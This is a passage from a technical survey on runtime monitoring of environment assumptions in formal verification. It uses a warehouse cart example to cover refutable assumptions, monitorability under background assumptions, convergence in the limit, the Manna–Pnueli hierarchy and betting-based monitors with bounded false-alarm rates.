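before it has to brake. With nobody within 20 metres, that is about 5.1 seconds. The assumption "the signal returns within t seconds" is weaker than the fixed deadline, because a cart that brakes for anybody within 3.81 metres never needs t to be less than 0.5. It is still always refutable. The harmless dropout of 0.6 seconds now refutes it only if somebody was within about 4.2 metres. However, the formula relies on the last frame before the dropout showing everybody who matters. A person who steps out from behind a shelf during the dropout may be much closer than D.

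### Mining assumptions from counterstrategies

Seshia builds on an earlier algorithm that searches only for refutable assumptions. Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), designed it for a car that drives itself most of the time and hands over to a human driver when an assumption fails. The algorithm combines conditions of the form

□(a → ¬X b)

where a describes the current inputs and outputs, and b describes the next inputs. Such a condition says that b never directly follows a, so two consecutive frames are enough to refute it.

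The algorithm starts from an unrealizable specification and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a counterstrategy, which is a plan by which the environment can force the system to violate the specification, and draw it as a graph.
2. Mark the failures. A state is a failure if the system has no permitted output left, or if it lies on a cycle in which the environment can trap the system forever.
3. Contract each cycle to a single point, so that the graph has no cycles left.
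4. Remove all states from which a failure is fewer than T steps away, where T is the time the driver needs to respond.
5. Find the cheapest set of edges whose removal cuts off the starting states from the rest of the danger. Each edge in this set becomes one condition of the form above.

Step 4 gives the alarm its lead time. The costs in step 5 keep unnecessary handovers rare because they reflect how likely an environment move is to end in failure and how long the driver would have to take over.

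In the main test, car A has to follow car B on a road divided into squares, and it sees two squares ahead unless another car blocks the view. Car C may cut in between and hide car B. With T = 1, the algorithm found three conditions, all for the situation where A is on square 4, B on square 6 and C on square 1. One is that C must not move up to square 3 while B stays on square 6. Such a move would look normal to a driver, and it doesn't always make A lose sight of B. As with the deadline for dropouts, raising alarms early means that some are unnecessary.

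A smaller example in the same paper goes wrong in an instructive way. The environment controls x and the system controls y. The specification assumes that x is off infinitely often. The system must keep y off whenever x is off, and must switch y on infinitely often. This is unrealizable, because the environment can leave x off forever. The algorithm proposes three conditions:

- After a frame with x and y both on, x is on.
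- After a frame with x and y both off, x is on.
- After a frame with x on and y off, x is on.

The remaining combination, x off and y on, would violate the system's rule. The conditions together force x to be on in every frame after the first, which contradicts the original assumption that x is off infinitely often. No run satisfies all the assumptions, so the guarantee holds trivially.

The second condition would have been enough by itself. It requires that x is never off twice in a row while y is off, so the system can switch y on infinitely often, and it still allows x to be off in alternate frames. The algorithm misses this solution because it contracts the cycle in which x stays off, and can then forbid the environment only from entering the cycle, not from remaining in it. A designer who uses mined assumptions should therefore check that some run satisfies all of them together with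 the original assumptions.

Seshia also lists limits of the method: it has to build the whole graph explicitly, it needs a world divided into discrete squares, and its sensor model is highly simplified.

### Monitoring relative to a background assumption

Instead of strengthening W2, an engineer can keep it and give the monitor a background assumption about the world. Henzinger and Saraç, in *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (2020), work out how this changes the classical definition of monitorability. Let B be the background assumption, which is again a set of traces. A finite trace u settles P under B if the traces in B that begin with u either all lie in P or all lie outside P. P is **monitorable under B** if every prefix of a trace in B has a finite continuation, also a prefix of a trace in B, that settles P under B. If B contains every trace, this is the classical definition.

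Their first example has the same form as W2. P says that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, and no finite trace settles it. Now let B say that if a second request comes before the first has had an acknowledgement, no acknowledgement will ever come again. Under B, any prefix can continue with two requests in a row, which refutes P, so P is monitorable under B. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a "next" and would apply to the very first request. The sentence beside it gives the intended meaning.)

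The example shows why monitorability is a poor test for assumptions in general. If one request arrives and nothing ever happens again, the run satisfies B and violates P, but no finite prefix of the run determines whether P holds. A safety proof needs the stronger condition that P is a *safety property relative to B*, meaning that every trace in B that violates P has a prefix that refutes P under B.

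A property that is monitorable in the classical sense can become unmonitorable when we assume more about the world. "W1 and W2" is classically monitorable only because a runner could appear at any time. Assuming W1 as background rules out a runner appearing, which was the only event that could have led to a verdict. That leaves only W2, which no finite trace can settle. Henzinger and Saraç give an example with the same structure.

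Relative safety doesn't have this problem. Suppose P is a safety property relative to B, and B′ is a stronger assumption, so B′ ⊆ B. Any trace in B′ that violates P is also in B, so it has a prefix u after which no continuation in B satisfies P. B′ adds no continuations, so u also refutes P under B′.

Weakening the background assumption can also prevent a monitor from reaching a verdict. Suppose the transmitter has an amber light. One technician believes that once the light comes on, every dropout will end, and another believes that the next dropout will be permanent. Under either belief, the light can settle W2, but with opposite verdicts. If the engineer assumes only that one of the two technicians is right, the light can't settle W2. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a property monitorable under each of two background assumptions is also monitorable under their disjunction, provided that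 the two never lead to opposite verdicts on the same run.

A background assumption can have its own monitor. Suppose pallets pass through three stations, and no station may ever have released more pallets than the one before it. A single monitor for this rule needs two counters, one for the difference between the first and second stations and one for the difference between the second and third. If the first pair of stations already has its own monitor, a second monitor can rely on its result and needs only one counter. Henzinger and Saraç prove a general version of this reduction for any number of counters.

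### The regress

For every property P, there is a liveness property relative to which P is a safety property. Henzinger and Saraç use the liveness part from Alpern and Schneider's theorem:

L = P ∪ ¬cl(P)

A trace in L that violates P lies outside cl(P), so it has a bad prefix. L can't be weakened any further, because every trace outside L violates P without having a bad prefix. Adding such a trace to the background would add a failure that the monitor can't detect.

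For "a occurs infinitely often", cl(P) contains all traces, so L is P itself. The same is true of W2. An engineer who used the construction to detect failures of W2 would therefore have to assume W2, which leaves no failures to detect. This looks like a regress, in which any support for an unrefutable assumption is another assumption that no trace can refute.

There are other background assumptions that a trace can refute and that also make W2 refutable. Let B be the assumption that a dropout longer than 0.5 seconds never ends. A signal that returns after 0.6 seconds refutes B, so B is a safety property. Under B, a dropout of more than 0.5 seconds refutes W2, so W2 is a safety property relative to B.

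However, W2 and B together require that every dropout ends and that those that end last at most 0.5 seconds, which is the deadline from the first remedy. The same holds whenever B is a safety property and P is a safety property relative to B. A trace that violates P ∩ B either violates B, and then has a bad prefix for B, or satisfies B but violates P, and then has a prefix that no trace in P ∩ B begins with. So P ∩ B is itself a safety property that implies P, and the second remedy is a case of the first whenever the background is refutable.

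The two formulations still differ in what the monitor can report. With the plain deadline, a dropout of 0.6 seconds permanently refutes the assumption. With W2 and B as separate assumptions, the monitor reports at 0.5 seconds that W2 is false if B is true. When the signal returns 0.1 seconds later, the monitor reports that B is false and withdraws the conclusion about W2. These two reports correspond to the outputs "violated under the assumption" and "assumption broken" in the framework of Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta.

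A monitor can refute an "eventually" only with the help of a background assumption that rules out the event after some finite trace. The heater's permanent fault plays this role in the example about boiling water, and so does the locked door that never opens again. Such claims of permanence are often refutable and often have a physical basis, such as a burnt-out component. But they cover only specific failures. If the signal can also vanish for a reason that isn't recorded, the monitor cannot detect some violations of W2.

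To cover all violations, the engineer could add the assumptions that the signal disappears permanently only if the transmitter is dead, and that a dead transmitter emits a fault code within one second. Together with the claim that the signal never returns after a fault code, these make W2 a safety property relative to the background. But the background now implies that a dropout without a fault code eventually ends, which no finite trace can refute, so the regress returns with a different assumption. A technician can kill a hundred transmitters on a test bench and check whether each emits its code within a second, whereas no bench test of comparable length can test W2 directly. The bench test doesn't cover the claim that a dead transmitter is the only cause of permanent dropouts. An inspection of the design can support that claim, although a monitor can't refute it.

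An unrefutable background assumption can be worth having if there is better evidence for it than for the assumption it supports. Otherwise, the proof still depends on an assumption with no better evidence than the original.

### Assuming that time never stops

One assumption of this kind is that time keeps advancing. It is so well supported that most people make it without noticing. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that the usual classification into safety and liveness doesn't fit properties with time limits. "The signal returns soon" behaves much like a safety property, but only because time advances. He therefore defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time.

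To see why the condition matters, suppose frames no longer arrive at a fixed rate and each carries a timestamp. The signal drops out at time 0 and should return by 0.5 seconds. The definition of a trace allows timestamps of 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, each halfway between the previous one and 0.5. If the signal is missing from all these frames, the trace violates the deadline. But no finite part of it is a bad prefix, because the signal could still return in the next frame, before the deadline. The deadline is therefore not a safety property if such traces are included.

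If we also make the background assumption that timestamps eventually exceed every number, some frame has a timestamp above 0.5. If the signal has been missing until then, that frame refutes the deadline. The deadline is therefore a safety property relative to the assumption that time progresses.

The progress of time is itself a liveness property, since any finite trace can continue with timestamps that grow without limit. No monitor can refute it, so strictly speaking the regress remains, but this doesn't make the cart unsafe. If the clock never passes 0.5 seconds in a run, a person and the cart have only half a second to approach each other, and the gap shrinks by no more than the 1.75 metres the margin already allows for.

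The assumption that time progresses can still add an unintended promise to a model. In many formal models, a deadline is a rule that the clock can't pass 0.5 until the signal has returned. Suppose that the signal also can't return while the transmitter is switched off. If somebody switches it off during a dropout, the clock can then never pass 0.5. Since time is assumed to progress, the model implies that nobody switches the transmitter off during a dropout. This is the same mistake as deriving "nobody locks door 3" from how often the door opens. Condition (C) fails, and a proof may depend on a promise that nobody in the warehouse has made. The remedy is to check that time can progress from every finite trace that the model allows.

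The progress of time also doesn't guarantee that frames keep arriving. If the computer that assembles the frames crashes, the trace stops, and a monitor that acts only on new frames never detects that the deadline has passed. Engineers handle this with a watchdog timer, a separate clock that triggers an action if it stops receiving a regular signal. A watchdog that brakes the cart when no frame has arrived for 0.2 seconds replaces the assumption that another frame always comes with the assumptions that its own clock keeps running and its connection to the brakes works.

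## Assumptions that can be checked only in the limit

A monitor for W2 outputs "?" after every frame, whether the signal is steady or gone for good. This is partly because Aceto and colleagues, like most of the literature, require every verdict to be permanent. Without that requirement, the monitor could output *true* or *false* after every frame, and later frames could overturn either verdict any number of times. No single output would be conclusive, but the sequence of outputs may still settle on the right answer.

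### Deciding, verifying and refuting in the limit

There are three standards for such a monitor and a property P:

- The monitor **decides P in the limit** if, on every trace, its output eventually stops changing and is then correct.
- The monitor **verifies P in the limit** if its output eventually stays *true* when P holds, and only then. When P fails, the output is *false* infinitely often.
- The monitor **refutes P in the limit** if its output is *true* infinitely often when P holds, and only then. When P fails, the output eventually stays *false*.

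The terms come from formal learning theory, which studies whether a method of inquiry converges to the truth as data accumulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces the field to work by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and Mark Gold in 1967. Kevin Kelly developed the theory of these standards in his book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, with a stream of data in place of the trace and a scientific hypothesis in place of P.

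W2 is the assumption that the signal returns after every dropout, or equivalently, that it is present infinitely often. A monitor that outputs *true* in frames with a signal and *false* in frames without one refutes W2 in the limit, because if the signal disappears for good, the output stays *false* from then on. For W3, the monitor outputs *true* when the floor is dry and *false* when it is wet. If the floor is dry from some moment on, the output stays *true*, so this monitor verifies W3 in the limit.

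A monitor can decide the property "W1 holds, or door 3 opens at some point" in the limit. It outputs *true* until somebody speeds while door 3 has never opened. It then switches to *false*, and back to *true* for good if the door opens. No finite trace refutes this property, but if somebody speeds and the door never opens, the output is correct from the moment of speeding.

### The adversary argument

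No monitor decides "p occurs infinitely often" in the limit. Suppose one did. An adversary who sees the outputs and controls p could then proceed as follows:

1. Withhold p until the monitor outputs *false*. This has to happen, because if p never came again, the property would fail and the output would settle on *false*.
2. Supply p in every frame until the monitor outputs *true*. This has to happen too, because if p came in every frame from now on, the property would hold and the output would settle on *true*.
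3. Go back to step 1.

Each step takes finitely many frames, so the adversary can repeat the steps forever. The resulting trace contains p infinitely often, but the output is *false* infinitely often, so it never settles on the correct answer.

The argument shows that every monitor, however much memory and computing power it has, fails on some trace. It does not assume that anyone in the warehouse is hostile. A monitor can refute W2 in the limit, but the argument also shows that none can verify it in the limit, because a monitor that verified it would have to output *false* in step 1 and *true* in step 2 for the same reasons.

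The reverse holds for W3. No monitor can refute it in the limit, because swapping that monitor's outputs would give one that verifies "the floor is wet infinitely often", which the adversary argument rules out. This is a problem for an engineer who wants to know when an assumption fails, because the output may return to *true* after every wet spell when W3 fails, whereas it stays *false* when W2 fails.

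W4 is the assumption that a door requested infinitely often opens infinitely often. No monitor can verify or refute it in the limit. If the cart requests the door in every frame, W4 holds exactly when the door opens infinitely often, which no monitor can verify in the limit. If the door never opens, W4 holds exactly when the cart requests it only finitely often, which no monitor can refute in the limit.

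A monitor with three outputs can do better. It outputs 2 when the door opens, 1 when the cart requests the door but the door stays shut, and 0 otherwise. W4 is true exactly when the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. If 2 keeps appearing, the door opens infinitely often. If 2 stops appearing but 1 doesn't, the cart keeps requesting the door and the door stays shut. If only 0 keeps appearing, the requests have stopped.

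### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, build properties of infinite traces from a set Φ of finite ones. They ask how many prefixes of a trace have to lie in Φ: all of them, at least one, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. If Φ is the set of finite traces after which a monitor outputs *true*, these four options match the standards for monitors:

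| Class | The property holds exactly when the output is *true* | Kelly's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | in every frame | refutable with certainty | W1 |
| Guarantee | in at least one frame | verifiable with certainty | Door 3 opens at some point |
| Recurrence | in infinitely many frames | refutable in the limit | W2 |
| Persistence | in all but finitely many frames | verifiable in the limit | W3 |

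*Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) proves the last two correspondences as theorems about monitors. The recurrence and persistence classes each contain all safety and all guarantee properties. W4 belongs to a larger class, reactivity, which consists of the Boolean combinations of recurrence properties. W2, W3 and W4 are all liveness properties, so the division into safety and liveness doesn't distinguish them. Manna and Pnueli describe the two classifications as orthogonal in some sense.

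Spot, a software library for temporal logic, can determine the class of a formula. In a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns by Dwyer and colleagues, it identifies 37 safety properties, one guarantee property and two Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties. A monitor can decide all 40 in the limit. The other 15 consist of 12 recurrence properties, one persistence property and two reactivity properties.

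Suppose the cart has two sensors, and the proof assumes that each signal is present infinitely often. Manna and Pnueli's construction combines these two recurrence properties in one monitor, which waits for the first signal, then waits for the second in a later frame, outputs *true* once, and starts again. A monitor that output *true* only when both signals were present at once would be wrong, because the signals could alternate forever.

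No such construction exists for "W2 and W3." If the floor is always dry, the conjunction reduces to W2, which no monitor can verify in the limit. If the signal never drops out, it reduces to W3, which no monitor can refute in the limit. A joint monitor is better for finding bad prefixes, but here the engineer learns more from two separate outputs than from one.

Manna and Pnueli also state that a property is both a recurrence and a persistence property exactly when it is an obligation property, meaning a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties. Henzinger and Saraç equate the properties that a monitor can decide in the limit with the obligation properties. Both claims hold for properties that a finite automaton can express, but not for all properties. A counterexample follows from a theorem of Henzinger and Saraç, which implies that every obligation property has a monitor whose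 output changes at most 2k times, for some fixed k.

Let n be the number of frames before the first dropout. After the dropout, count the frames in which door 3 opens, stopping when the count reaches n. The property holds if the final count is even or if there is no dropout. A monitor that outputs *true* before the dropout and whenever the count is even decides this property in the limit, because the count changes at most n times. But n can be arbitrarily large, and an adversary can force about n changes in the output by opening the door once each time the output is correct for the current count. No fixed k bounds the number of changes, so the property is not an obligation property.

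### Provisional verdicts

Engineers who want a more informative verdict than "?" often use RV-LTL, a version of temporal logic by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. It keeps the permanent verdicts and splits "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the run ended with the latest frame. Henzinger and Saraç mention a similar scheme by Falcone and colleagues, with the outputs "currently true" and "currently false", under which every property of traces counts as monitorable.

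If a warning lamp alternates between on and off forever, □◇(lamp on) is true and ◇□(lamp on) is false. But if the run ended now, each formula would hold exactly when the lamp is on in the last frame, because no frame follows it. The verdict for both formulas therefore alternates forever between "presumably true" and "presumably false". To interpret this alternation, an operator has to know whether the formula expresses a recurrence property, like the first, or a persistence property, like the second.

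For W4, even that isn't enough. Suppose the cart requests the door in every second frame, and the door opens in the frames between. W4 is true, and the verdict is "presumably false" in the frames with a request and "presumably true" in the others. If the cart makes the same requests but the door never opens, W4 is false and the verdicts are identical. The three numerical outputs do distinguish the two runs, giving 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on for the first and 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for the second.

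### Long-run averages

W6 limits the long-run share of missed frames to 1%. Let xₙ be the share of misses among the first n frames. This share may not converge as n grows. For example, if the detector alternates between phases with no misses and phases with 2% misses, and each phase is ten times as long as everything before it, xₙ swings between about 0.17% and 1.83% forever. To cover such cases, let W6 mean that for every positive margin, xₙ eventually stays below 1% plus that margin. W6 is then false in the example, because xₙ keeps returning to about 1.83%.

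No finite prefix of a run affects whether W6 holds. If the detector misses all of the first million frames and none after that, the share of frames missed so far falls to 1% after 100 million frames and tends to 0. If it misses none of the first million frames and all the later ones, the share tends to 100%.

The obvious monitor outputs *true* when xₙ is at most 1%. It fails on the detector that repeatedly misses people for 100 frames and then detects them for the next 9,900. W6 holds because the running share converges to 1%, but it converges from above, so the monitor outputs *true* only at the end of each 10,000-frame cycle.

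No other monitor can verify or refute W6 in the limit, as two further adversaries show:

- *Against refutation*: the adversary lets the detector work perfectly until the output is *true*, then makes it miss frames until the running share exceeds 2%, and repeats this forever. W6 is false, but the output is *true* infinitely often.
- *Against verification*: the adversary makes the detector miss 2% of frames, evenly spaced, until the monitor has output *false* and the running share is close to 2%. It then does the same with 1.5%, 1.25% and so on, halving the excess over 1% each time. The output has to become *false* in every stage, because any of these rates would violate W6 if it continued forever. But over the whole run the running share tends to 1%, so W6 holds.

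A slightly stronger assumption avoids the problem, namely that the running share eventually stays below 1% by some fixed margin. The monitor starts with a margin of 0.5% and outputs *true* while the running share is below 1% minus the margin. Otherwise it outputs *false* and halves the margin. If the assumption is true, the margin eventually stops shrinking and the output stays *true*. If the assumption is false, the running share eventually fails this test at every margin, so the output is *false* infinitely often. The monitor therefore verifies this assumption in the limit, and the proof can use it in place of W6 because it implies W6.

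### Outputting a number instead of a verdict

The difficulty comes from requiring a yes-or-no answer. If the monitor reports xₙ instead, its output converges to the long-run share whenever there is one. Henzinger and Saraç develop a general theory of monitors with numerical outputs, and their main examples concern server response times. Tracking the longest response time so far takes two counters, and this value can only rise, so it is always a lower bound on the final value. Computing the average takes three counters and a division, and the average can move in either direction, so it never provides an upper or lower bound on the final value.

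When the running average doesn't converge, Henzinger and Saraç use the lowest level it keeps returning to. For the detector with growing phases, that level would be 0.17%, which is too lenient for a safety proof.

A running average also reacts more slowly the longer it runs. Suppose somebody is always in view, and the detector fails completely after missing 0.8% of the frames so far. The running miss rate passes 1% about three minutes after the failure if the detector had been running for one day, but almost five hours after it if the detector had been running for 100 days.

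*Monitoring Event Frequencies* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl, 2019) examines how much memory a monitor can save if its output only has to be correct in the limit. The main example is the mode, the most frequent event in a sequence. Reporting the exact mode after every event takes roughly as many counters as there are kinds of event, which is more than four billion if the events are internet addresses. The paper's alternative needs four counters. It divides the sequence into chunks of 1, 2, 3, … events and compares only two kinds of event in each chunk, a candidate and a challenger. If the candidate does not occur more often than the challenger, the challenger replaces it. In either case, the first event of the next chunk becomes the new challenger. Two counters record the frequencies of the candidate and the challenger, and the other two keep track of the chunks.

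The method assumes that the events come from a connected Markov chain, a random process with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current one and every state can lead to every other. As the chunks grow, the true mode (the most frequent kind of event) becomes less likely to be outnumbered by chance, so with probability 1 it eventually becomes the candidate and remains so. If two kinds of event tie for the highest frequency, then with probability 1 the observed mode keeps switching between them, and there is no single mode to converge to.

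Ferrère and colleagues extend the result to any Boolean combination of linear inequalities between frequencies, again with four counters. "Misses make up more than 1% of all frames" is such an inequality. So if a connected Markov chain describes the detector and the true frequency of misses isn't exactly 1%, a monitor can decide W6 in the limit with probability 1. A detector that misses each frame independently with probability 1% satisfies W6, but its running share of misses keeps moving above and below 1% forever.

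The argument here depends largely on the Markov assumption, which excludes both adversaries and the ever-longer phases. Relying on an assumption in this way fits Kelly's approach. *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* quotes a passage in which he declines to accept or reject a scientist's assumptions and asks whether reliable induction is possible relative to them. The review adds, on Kelly's behalf, that another scientist who doesn't share the assumptions can investigate them. The cart's engineer can likewise test the Markov assumption separately.

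### At most m misses in every n frames

The assumption that no n consecutive frames contain more than m misses can replace W6, and a monitor can refute it. It implies that the long-run share of misses is at most m/n, because the run can be divided into successive stretches of n frames. The monitor only has to store the times of the last m misses. It raises an alarm if a new miss comes fewer than n frames after the oldest of them.

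Many choices of m and n imply W6, but they differ in what they allow in the short run. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the detector may still miss a person for 100 frames in a row. With m = 1 and n = 100, it can never miss two frames in a row, but this choice also rejects good detectors. A detector that misses each frame independently with probability 0.5% comfortably satisfies W6, yet the monitor raises its first alarm after little more than a minute on average.

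An engineer can combine two limits, such as at most 100 misses in every 10,000 frames and at most 3 in every 10. The first implies W6. The second ensures that the cart never travels more than 0.6 metres during consecutive misses. The same detector would exceed the second limit only about once in three weeks of continuous running.

### Acting at a finite time

An operator has to decide at a particular moment whether to stop the cart, and a guarantee about the limit doesn't constrain the monitor's output at that moment. Any monitor that refutes W2 in the limit still does so if we replace its first billion outputs with *true*, but at ten frames per second it then outputs *true* through every dropout for more than three years. Even with a sensible monitor, the operator can't tell whether the verdict will change again, unless the property has a known bound on the number of changes. For example,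 with "W1 holds, or door 3 opens at some point", a change from *false* back to *true* is final.

The usual reply is that convergence in the limit is a minimum requirement for a monitor. If a monitor fails it, then on some runs no amount of further data will correct the monitor. If every monitor fails it, the engineer can stop looking for a better algorithm and change the question instead. For W4, that means using three outputs instead of two, and for W6, it means assuming that the share is below 1% by some margin.

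This reply justifies the theory, but it doesn't give a rule for when the operator should act. Any such rule triggers on certain finite traces, such as those that end with 0.5 seconds of *false*. The runs on which the rule never triggers form a safety property, because any trace that triggers the rule is a bad prefix. An operator who stops the cart after 0.5 seconds of *false* from the W2 monitor therefore enforces the 0.5-second deadline, even if the proof still cites W2.

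## Assumptions stated as probabilities

Under W5, the detector misses a visible person with probability at most 0.01 in each frame, whatever happened in earlier frames. A detector that satisfies W5 can still miss somebody ten frames in a row, with probability up to 0.01¹⁰, so ten straight misses don't refute W5. No other finite trace refutes it either, because W5 allows both a miss and a detection in every frame.

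A finite trace refutes a probabilistic assumption outright only if the assumption makes that trace impossible. If the cart's model gives probability zero to a door opening without a request, a single such opening refutes it, just as one runner refutes W1. Kurečka and colleagues let their monitors raise an alarm immediately in such cases, but focus on failures in which everything observed was possible under the model.

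W5 is a set of probability distributions over traces rather than a set of traces, so even an infinite trace wouldn't be enough to determine whether it holds. For example, a detector whose miss probability is 2% in the first frame and 1% afterwards violates W5, but it can produce any trace that a detector satisfying W5 can produce.

### Alarms that are rarely false

A monitor can raise alarms with a bounded false-alarm probability instead of refuting an assumption. Kurečka and colleagues describe a model by giving, for every history of observations, an *uncertainty set* of the probability distributions that the next observation may have. For W5, this set contains every distribution with a miss probability of at most 0.01. An environment is consistent with the model if its true distribution lies in the uncertainty set after every history that can occur. A monitor is **α-valid** if the probability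 that it ever raises an alarm is at most α in every consistent environment.

Running a separate test each day does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If an engineer tests W5 every evening on that day's frames, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, even though the detector is fine.

### Betting against the model

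One way to build an α-valid monitor is to let it gamble against the model with imaginary money. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before each observation, it announces a payoff e(x) for every possible outcome x, and the observed outcome multiplies its wealth by the payoff:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ · e(xₜ₊₁)

The bet is fair if no distribution p in the uncertainty set gives the monitor an expected gain:

Σₓ p(x) e(x) ≤ 1

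The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. It may base each bet on everything it has observed so far.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, shows that this monitor is α-valid. In a consistent environment, the expected wealth never rises above 1, because every bet is fair. This remains true if the monitor stops betting when it raises the alarm and keeps its wealth from then on. In that case, its wealth at frame n is at least 1/α in every run with an alarm by frame n, so

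(1/α) · P(alarm by frame n) ≤ expected wealth at frame n ≤ 1

The probability of an alarm by frame n is therefore at most α for every n, so the probability of ever raising an alarm is also at most α. Statisticians call such a wealth process a test supermartingale. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the bound holds for every distribution in the model if the process is a supermartingale under each of them.

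Kurečka and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that moves along a line of cells. According to the model, an attempted move to the right succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips to the left. The monitor bets with a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure. The expected payoff is highest at 0.85, where it is

0.85 · 1.1 + 0.15 · 0.4 = 0.995

so the bet is fair. Now suppose that a wind, which the model omits, raises the true probability to 0.95. If the agent always tries to move right, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

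0.95 · ln 1.1 + 0.05 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step. The alarm requires ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so it comes after about 67 steps. With α at one in a million, it comes after about 309 steps, since the waiting time depends only on the logarithm of 1/α. If the true probability is 0.85, as the model allows, the logarithm falls by about 0.056 per step and the wealth dwindles to nothing.

A high expected payoff isn't enough. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and 0 for failure is also fair, and with the wind its expected payoff is about 1.12. But the monitor loses all its money at the first slip and can never recover.

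If the monitor knew the true distribution q, it could place the bet with the fastest growth. It would look for the distribution p in the uncertainty set that is closest to q in the sense of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

and pay q(x)/p(x) for each outcome. The divergence is then the growth rate. In the example, the closest permitted probability is 0.85, so the payoffs are 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33, and the alarm comes after about 59 steps.

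### A betting monitor for W5

For W5, a monitor can bet on a miss rate of 3%, which multiplies its money by 3 after a miss and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after a detection. It bets only in frames where somebody is visible. If the miss rate is 3%, the alarm comes after about 228 such frames, or 23 seconds if somebody is always in view. The monitor can also divide its money among bets on many different miss rates, because a combination of fair bets is also fair. It then eventually raises the alarm with probability 1 if the miss probability stays above 1% by some fixed margin and people keep appearing.

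A detector may work for a day and then fail. After 864,000 perfect frames with somebody in view, a monitor that always placed the 3% bet has lost almost all its money, and it needs about 16,000 misses, or 27 minutes of total failure, to raise the alarm. Opening a new account in every frame shortens this delay. Account k receives 1/(k(k+1)) of the initial money and doesn't bet before frame k. These shares add up to 1, so the monitor is still α-valid. If the detector fails completely after a day, the newest account alone triggers the alarm within 28 misses, or under three seconds. At 2 m/s the cart can travel more than 5 metres in that time, so the alarm may come too late for the person whom the detector is missing, but the engineer learns from it that the proof no longer applies. Kurečka and colleagues mention a related construction, the e-detector, for models that fit at first and stop fitting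 at an unknown time.

### Why betting is enough for this kind of model

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if every uncertainty set in a model is a polytope, meaning the set of all weighted averages of finitely many distributions, then for every α-valid monitor there is an α-valid betting monitor that raises its first alarm no later on every history consistent with the model. Combining the observations in some other way therefore can't produce earlier valid alarms than betting can. W5 meets the polytope condition because its uncertainty set consists of all weighted averages of two distributions, with miss probabilities 0 and 0.01.

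Their proof uses general results about supermartingales, but there is a short direct argument. Take any α-valid monitor. For each history h, let V(h) be the highest probability of an alarm, now or later, under any consistent environment after h (or the supremum, if no environment attains it). Before the first observation, V is at most α. A bettor with wealth V(h)/α therefore starts with at most 1 and reaches 1/α no later than the original alarm, because V(h) is 1 once the alarm has occurred.

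This bettor's bets are fair. If some permitted distribution p made the expected value of V after the next observation larger than V(h), an environment could use p for that observation and then continue in whatever way makes an alarm most likely. The probability of an alarm after h would then exceed V(h), which contradicts the definition of V.

The argument requires that any permitted distribution can follow each history, regardless of which distributions came earlier, but it doesn't need polytopes. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (Clerico, 2026) proves a similar theorem for assumptions that confine the conditional mean of a measured quantity to a convex set at every step. Its framework also covers any restriction on the next observation when there are only finitely many possible observations.

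### What the monitor bets on

The theorem guarantees that a good betting monitor exists, but the engineer still has to find good bets without knowing the true probabilities. Two earlier kinds of monitor do this in opposite ways.

A transition-wise monitor estimates the probabilities separately for every state and bets on its estimates. Fields, Javidi and Shekhar developed such a test in 2025 for a single fully specified Markov chain. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, extended the approach to sets of chains and proved that their test has the shortest possible expected detection time as α approaches zero. However, such a monitor has to estimate the effect of the same wind separately in every cell.

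A score-based monitor pools scores across all states. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score each prediction with a rule such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Their monitor reports an interval that, with high probability, contains the average expected score throughout the run. It needs only three counters and takes about 260 microseconds per observation, even with a million possible next states. The interval estimates how well the model predicts but doesn't test the model, so Kurečka and colleagues built bets from the same scores to make a comparison possible.

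Their own monitor lets the engineer choose *features*, which are numbers that describe each possible transition, such as the coordinates of the next cell. It runs many betting rules based on these features in parallel, each with its own share of the money. The logarithm of its wealth falls behind that of the best fixed rule of this kind by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The following detection times are for a line of 13 cells with wind, where the agent chooses "left" 90% of the time:

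| Monitor | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Told the true probabilities | 130 |
| Coordinates as features | 350 |
| Score-based | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | 2,100 |

Score-based monitors can also miss errors that cancel out on average. Suppose the agent chooses left and right equally often. The model gives every intended move a success probability of 0.75, but wind makes moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. The model is wrong about both directions, but the average success probability is still 0.75. The Brier score is 0.125 for a success and 1.125 for a failure, so the long-run average is 0.375, exactly as the model predicts. No bet that depends only on the predicted probabilities can detect this error, however long the run, but a monitor that distinguishes right from left detects it easily.

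Kurečka and colleagues compared the monitors on 925 cases in 18 Markov chains from a standard benchmark collection and five grid worlds with wind. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with α = 0.05. In the 148 cases where the model was true, every monitor's share of false alarms stayed below 5%. In the other cases, an oracle with access to the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. Their monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the transition-wise one. In the grid worlds, giving their monitor coordinates as features nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the wind.

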